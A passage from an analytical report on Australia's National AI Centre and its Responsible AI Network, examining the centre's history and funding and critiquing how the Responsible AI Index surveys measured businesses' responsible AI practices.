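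Some applicants fared worse after the retraining. Out of every 1,000 women who would have repaid, the original model rejected about 270 and the retrained one about 320. For men, the number fell only from about 350 to 330. Much of the new equality therefore came from rejecting more creditworthy women, although the lender also approved fewer women who would default. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the owner considers it worse to reject people who would repay or to approve people who would default. Dudík and colleagues treated the two harms alike and listed this among the limitations of their analysis.

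The remaining gap is also uncertain, by about 0.6 points for wrongful rejections and 2 points for wrongful approvals. A test of this size could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.3 points from no gap.

A bank copying the exercise would also need data on its applicants' sex to compare men and women, but the privacy principle encourages it to collect less data. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could gather a separate dataset for testing from people who give permission and are paid. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* presents a similar loan analysis with code.

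### A simpler first step, and a busy end to 2023

Solar's own first recommendation to companies, to adopt a policy on generative AI, was much easier to follow, since even a firm with no technical staff can write one. She told the Royal Society that companies must adopt one because their staff were already using generative AI. She said that 30 to 40% of employees did so and that 68% were "not telling anyone about it", but gave no source for either number. Her reasoning does not depend on these figures, since a manager who doesn't know which services employees use cannot know what company information they are sharing.

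After its AI Leadership Summit in March 2023, the centre held another in Sydney later that year, this time with CEDA. CEDA's *AI Leadership Summit 2023* (2023) places it soon after Husic announced $17 million to train small and medium enterprises in AI. The speakers included Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the industry department, and Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum.

Australia's first AI Month ran from 15 November to 15 December. The Minister for Industry and Science promised more than 50 events around the country and opened an exhibition in Canberra of digital art about generative AI (*AI Month to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2023). The campaign covered AI in general, and the network's webinar on data was a small part of it.

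It is unclear how many businesses joined the network. Donnellan published a photograph of CEDA's chief executive, Melinda Cilento, at the March summit holding a sign that read "Member of the Responsible AI Network", but CEDA was already a partner. The National AI Centre's page about the network lists the partners but not the number of members. When Solar left, she said the centre's efforts had reached "thousands of businesses", but that could include anyone who watched a webinar. Without a count by firm size, nobody can tell whether the easy sign-up attracted the small companies it suited.

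### A new home for the centre

The June 2023 publication was used outside business. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a common framework for assuring their own AI systems. Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024) reports that this framework draws on the June 2023 publication. Gradient Institute is describing the influence of its own work, and it does not say which of the 26 practices the governments took up.

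The centre moved from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. iTnews reported that the 2024 Budget provided $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and a new advisory board. That is more than twice the roughly $9.8 million the 2021 plan appears to have left for the centre, although the new sum also had to pay for the board.

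At about the same time, the government restored some of the direct help for small firms that it had cancelled in 2023. Husic announced four AI Adopt centres, which would share $16.3 million and offer free training to small and medium enterprises. According to InnovationAus' *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*, the centres would also take part in the network. Their funding was well under half the $44 million once meant for the capability centres, but they could help the network reach businesses that would not look for a webinar themselves.

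Solar left on 15 November 2024, according to How's *Gig guide*. Husic credited her and her team with developing the country's first set of AI safety standards. At the launch, Solar had suggested that the network might one day produce a voluntary code. The centre's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which builds on the eight ethics principles, comes close to that. Her successor, Lee Hickin, also came from Microsoft, which sells AI to the businesses the centre advises. He had spent 18 years there, including five as chief technology officer of its Australian business, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*.

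The network continued after the move. In May 2026 the National AI Centre still had a page for it on the department's website, which listed all nine founding partners and a tenth, the Governance Institute, which brings expertise in corporate governance and risk management. The centre had also added design as a seventh pillar. The network still had no partner whose job was to represent consumers or workers.

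That month the government also launched AI.gov.au as a "front door for AI", offering businesses guidance, planning tools and case studies (LabOnline, *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use*, 2026). The centre had once described the network as the central gateway to such material, but the new website appears to have taken over much of that role.

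## How the government meant to measure success

On 17 March 2023, the day after the launch, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent Husic a short briefing, *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), which the department later released under freedom of information law. They told him that a second Responsible AI Index, a survey of how responsibly Australian organisations use AI, would come out in early April. They called it "an opportunity to benchmark the success" of policies such as the network, and said they would use it from then on "as a measure of success".

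Those two sentences come from a note that is mostly about publicity. The officials wanted to tell Husic the release date and offer him a chance to comment in the press. They set no target for the network and no date for checking it, and they did not explain how they would distinguish the network's effect from other changes.

### The baseline survey

The market research company Fifth Quadrant ran the survey and developed the index with Catriona Wallace, founder of the Responsible Metaverse Alliance. The first edition came out in 2021 in partnership with companies including Insurance Australia Group and Telstra, according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*.

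Fifth Quadrant surveyed people at 439 organisations between 24 October and 9 November 2022 for the second edition of its index, the *Responsible AI Index 2022*. The survey took place four months before the network's launch, so its timing was good for a baseline. Respondents came from an online business panel and helped to decide their organisation's AI strategy. Every organisation either used AI or planned to within a year, and had at least 20 staff, so the survey excluded the ten-person firms that could most easily have joined the network.

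Each organisation received a score out of 100, and three-quarters of it came from self-ratings. Respondents marked their organisation from 0 to 10 on 16 statements about leadership, governance, skills, data and monitoring. The other quarter depended on how many of 13 listed actions the organisation had taken, such as reviewing its algorithms for bias or getting legal advice on liability. Fifth Quadrant included this count to correct for overly generous self-ratings.

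A quarter of the score is not enough to do that. The table shows two hypothetical companies, assuming ratings and actions convert to points proportionally.

| Hypothetical company | Average self-rating | Actions taken | Points from ratings | Points from actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, confident | 8 out of 10 | 3 of 13 | 60 | 5.8 | 65.8 |
| B, self-critical | 5 out of 10 | 13 of 13 | 37.5 | 25 | 62.5 |

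Company B has done everything on the list but ranks below Company A. Company B would be in the "Initiating" band (50 to 64), and Company A would be in the "Developing" band (65 to 79).

Something similar happened in the real data. Fewer organisations took each of the 13 actions in 2022 than in 2021, and the published percentages add up to a drop from about 3.8 actions per organisation to 3.0. The headline mean score still rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.1, so higher self-ratings must have more than offset the drop.

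In the survey, 70% of respondents said they had heard of the AI Ethics Principles, up from 57% a year earlier. The centre, by contrast, said that many participants in its listening tour did not know about them. The principles may have been better known than the centre suggested, although it is easy to say yes to such a survey question, and having heard of the principles does not mean using them.

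### Where 82% and 24% came from

Most respondents believed their organisation already followed the principles. For each principle, Fifth Quadrant asked whether they agreed with a statement such as "Our AI systems are designed to be human-centered at their core", and between 77% and 85% did. The full report also gives a range of 75% to 83%, apparently after subtracting the percentage who disagreed.

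Far fewer had acted. Only 26% of organisations had taken the most common of the 13 actions, and 16% had taken the least common, hiring non-technical consultants. The 282 organisations already using AI had adopted an average of 3.6 practices from a separate list of 15, and even those in the two highest bands averaged 4.3.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022 Executive Summary* turns this contrast into two numbers by pairing each principle with one action.

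| Principle | Agreed with the statement | Action chosen for comparison | Had taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 81% | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% |
| Human-centred values | 77% | Reviewed databases for bias | 23% |
| Fairness | 79% | Reviewed algorithms for bias | 26% |
| Privacy and security | 84% | Hired technical consultants or professionals | 24% |
| Reliability and safety | 84% | Monitored outcomes for customers or employees | 25% |
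| Transparency and explainability | 84% | Wrote materials explaining the AI's inputs and decisions | 26% |
| Contestability | 80% | Set up a way for people to seek redress | 23% |
| Accountability | 85% | Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 23% |
| **Average** | **82%** | | **24%** |

The averages were soon reported as shares of businesses. In its publicity, Fifth Quadrant (2023) wrote that 82% of businesses were confident in their approach but only 24% were "taking deliberate actions". When CSIRO promoted the network's first major publication that June, it said "less than 24 per cent had actual measures in place", and Gradient Institute used nearly the same words. The eight published figures average exactly 24%, so the "less than" has no visible basis.

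The share of businesses that had taken at least one of the eight actions could be anywhere from 26% to 100%, and treating the average across the actions as that share is the larger mistake. The same eight figures would result if about a quarter of organisations had taken nearly all of the actions and the rest none, or if every organisation had taken one or two.

Some of the actions are also poor measures of the principles they are paired with. A bank with its own security engineers has little reason to hire technical consultants, but without them it would count as having taken no action on privacy. The survey does support the more modest claim that organisations were far more likely to endorse the principles than to report any particular step towards them.

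### The 2024 and 2025 editions

The next survey, now sponsored by the centre, ran from 11 March to 22 April 2024. This was about a year after the network's launch, and the survey could have been the first check on the network's progress. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) covers 413 organisations with at least 20 staff and reports a mean score of 44 out of 100.

Fifth Quadrant had replaced the scoring method, so the drop from 62 to 44 does not mean that organisations had become less responsible. The new method removed the self-ratings and scored organisations on 38 practices in five areas: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, and explainability and contestability. An organisation earned two points for a practice it had carried out, one for a practice it planned to carry out within twelve months, and none otherwise. Each area counted for a fifth of the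 total.

The new score is a better measure because it depends on what organisations report doing rather than on how well they think they do it. But it also includes credit for plans, which made up about 11 of the 44 points, judging by the published figures for each practice. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

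Fifth Quadrant warned that most of the 2024 data could not be compared with earlier years. The sample had also changed, because organisations that only intended to start using AI, which made up 11% of respondents in 2022, no longer qualified. The improved method left the government without the baseline that officials had chosen for the network a year earlier.

The ranking by size may depend heavily on the method. In 2022 the smallest organisations (20 to 99 staff) had the highest average score, 64.0. Under the new method the largest scored highest, and by 2025 they led the smallest by 47 to 40. Small firms, which the network was meant to help, may have rated themselves generously in 2022, or the longer list of practices may suit big companies with specialist staff.

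Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) kept the scoring rule but expanded the list to 45 practices, partly to match the centre's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It placed 12% of 418 organisations in the "Leading" band (a score of 70 or more), up from 8% the year before. With samples of this size, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from zero to eight points. The mean score fell from 44 to 43, and the share of organisations scoring at least 50 fell from 36% to 35%.

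A few practices appear in all four editions in much the same words, so they offer a rough comparison across the break.

| Practice | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced legal advice on liability | 25% | 23% | 35% | 34% |
| Wrote materials explaining the AI's inputs and decisions | 27% | 26% | 39% | 42% |
| Hired a more diverse workforce | 24% | 18% | 28% | 26% |
| Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 23% | 25% | 28% |
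| Monitored outcomes for customers or employees | 30% | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| Reviewed global best practice | 30% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 29% | 22% | 22% | 25% |

Only legal advice and explanatory materials clearly rose above their 2021 level. The other five dipped in 2022 and had roughly recovered by 2025, so later years look better against the 2022 baseline than against 2021. In 2024, Fifth Quadrant also changed how it asked about practices, which may account for some of the increases.

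Awareness of the AI Ethics Principles, another figure that is fairly comparable across the two years, was 67% in 2024, slightly below the 70% of 2022. Fifth Quadrant nonetheless took the 2024 figure as a sign that the department's promotion of the principles was "having a significant impact". The three-point drop could be chance, but it does not support that interpretation.

Fifth Quadrant later offered a self-assessment version of the index, also sponsored by the centre. Nearly 250 organisations completed it, and their average score was 44. In *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, Fifth Quadrant argues that the two samples' similar averages suggest a fair picture of the country. But among the organisations that chose to assess themselves, 21% were "Leading" and 31% were in the lowest band, compared with 12% and 17% in the 2025 survey, so the similar averages may be a coincidence.

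### Why the index cannot credit the network

None of the published editions of the index separates the network's members from other organisations. Even if the index's design had not changed, it therefore could not have shown how much of any rise in scores the network caused.

Other events could also have changed how organisations managed AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, just after the baseline fieldwork ended, and by 2024 about 62% of the organisations surveyed used generative AI. A company might write its first AI policy because of a workshop, or because its staff had started pasting customer records into a chatbot. The government was also running other programs, including AI Month and the new safety standard.

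Newcomers also changed the results. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of AI-using organisations with less than four years' experience rose from 69% to 79%. In 2025 these organisations averaged 42, while more experienced ones averaged 54. If both groups had averaged the same in 2024, the larger share of newcomers alone would have lowered the average among AI users by about 1.2 points. The small fall in the overall mean could therefore have happened without any individual company's score falling.

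Gradient Institute, one of the network's knowledge partners, also supported the baseline edition of the Responsible AI Index, which IAG and the toll-road operator Transurban sponsored. IAG had backed the institute's creation in 2018 and still sponsored the institute, according to Gradient Institute's *IAG sponsors 2nd edition of Responsible AI Index*. Fifth Quadrant's infographic of the results, *The Responsible AI Index*, refers readers to Gradient Institute's training courses and to the guide that the institute was preparing with the centre.

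The centre then paid for the 2024 and 2025 editions. It stood to benefit from results that showed a gap large enough to justify its work and, later, signs that the gap was closing. Nothing suggests that anyone altered the results, and the mean fell by a point, which did not make the sponsor look good. But the clearest errors, the inflated reading of the 24% and the claim about awareness, both favoured the case for the government's efforts.

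### What a better test would compare

To judge the network, the centre would have to follow the same companies over time. It could record which practices each member had in place when it joined, ask again a year later, and do the same for similar companies that had not joined. If, for example, members went from 10 practices to 15 while the others went from 10 to 13, the centre could credit the network with at most two of the five extra practices.

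The centre already collected some of the data it would need. Its sign-up form asked for a company's sector, size and use of AI, which would help to find comparable non-members, and a short checklist of practices would have supplied a baseline. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026) describes a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium enterprises that the centre has since commissioned, also from Fifth Quadrant. Adding a question about network membership to that survey would be a cheap way to begin.

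Companies that join a responsible AI network may already intend to improve, and matching them with non-members on size and sector would not correct for that. To address this, the centre could offer something scarce, such as a session with an adviser, to a random half of applicants and to the rest a year later. If 25% of companies would have adopted a practice anyway and the session raised that to 35%, the centre would need roughly 330 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

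Measuring success would also have to involve more than survey answers. A lender can truthfully report that it reviewed its algorithm for bias, even if it found a large gap between men and women and did nothing about it. Assessors could ask a sample of companies for their impact assessments or test results, and check whether error rates had changed for applicants.
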